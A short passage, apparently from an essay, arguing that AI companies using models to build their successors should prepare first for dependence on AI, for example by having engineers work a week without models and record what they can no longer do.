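AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so new models, the scouts in the analogy, could start landing closer together. Preparing for dependence on AI is therefore most urgent at these companies, even while the rest of the world is still setting terms for the scouts. A company could begin by having its engineers build and test something important for a week without any model and record what they could no longer do.
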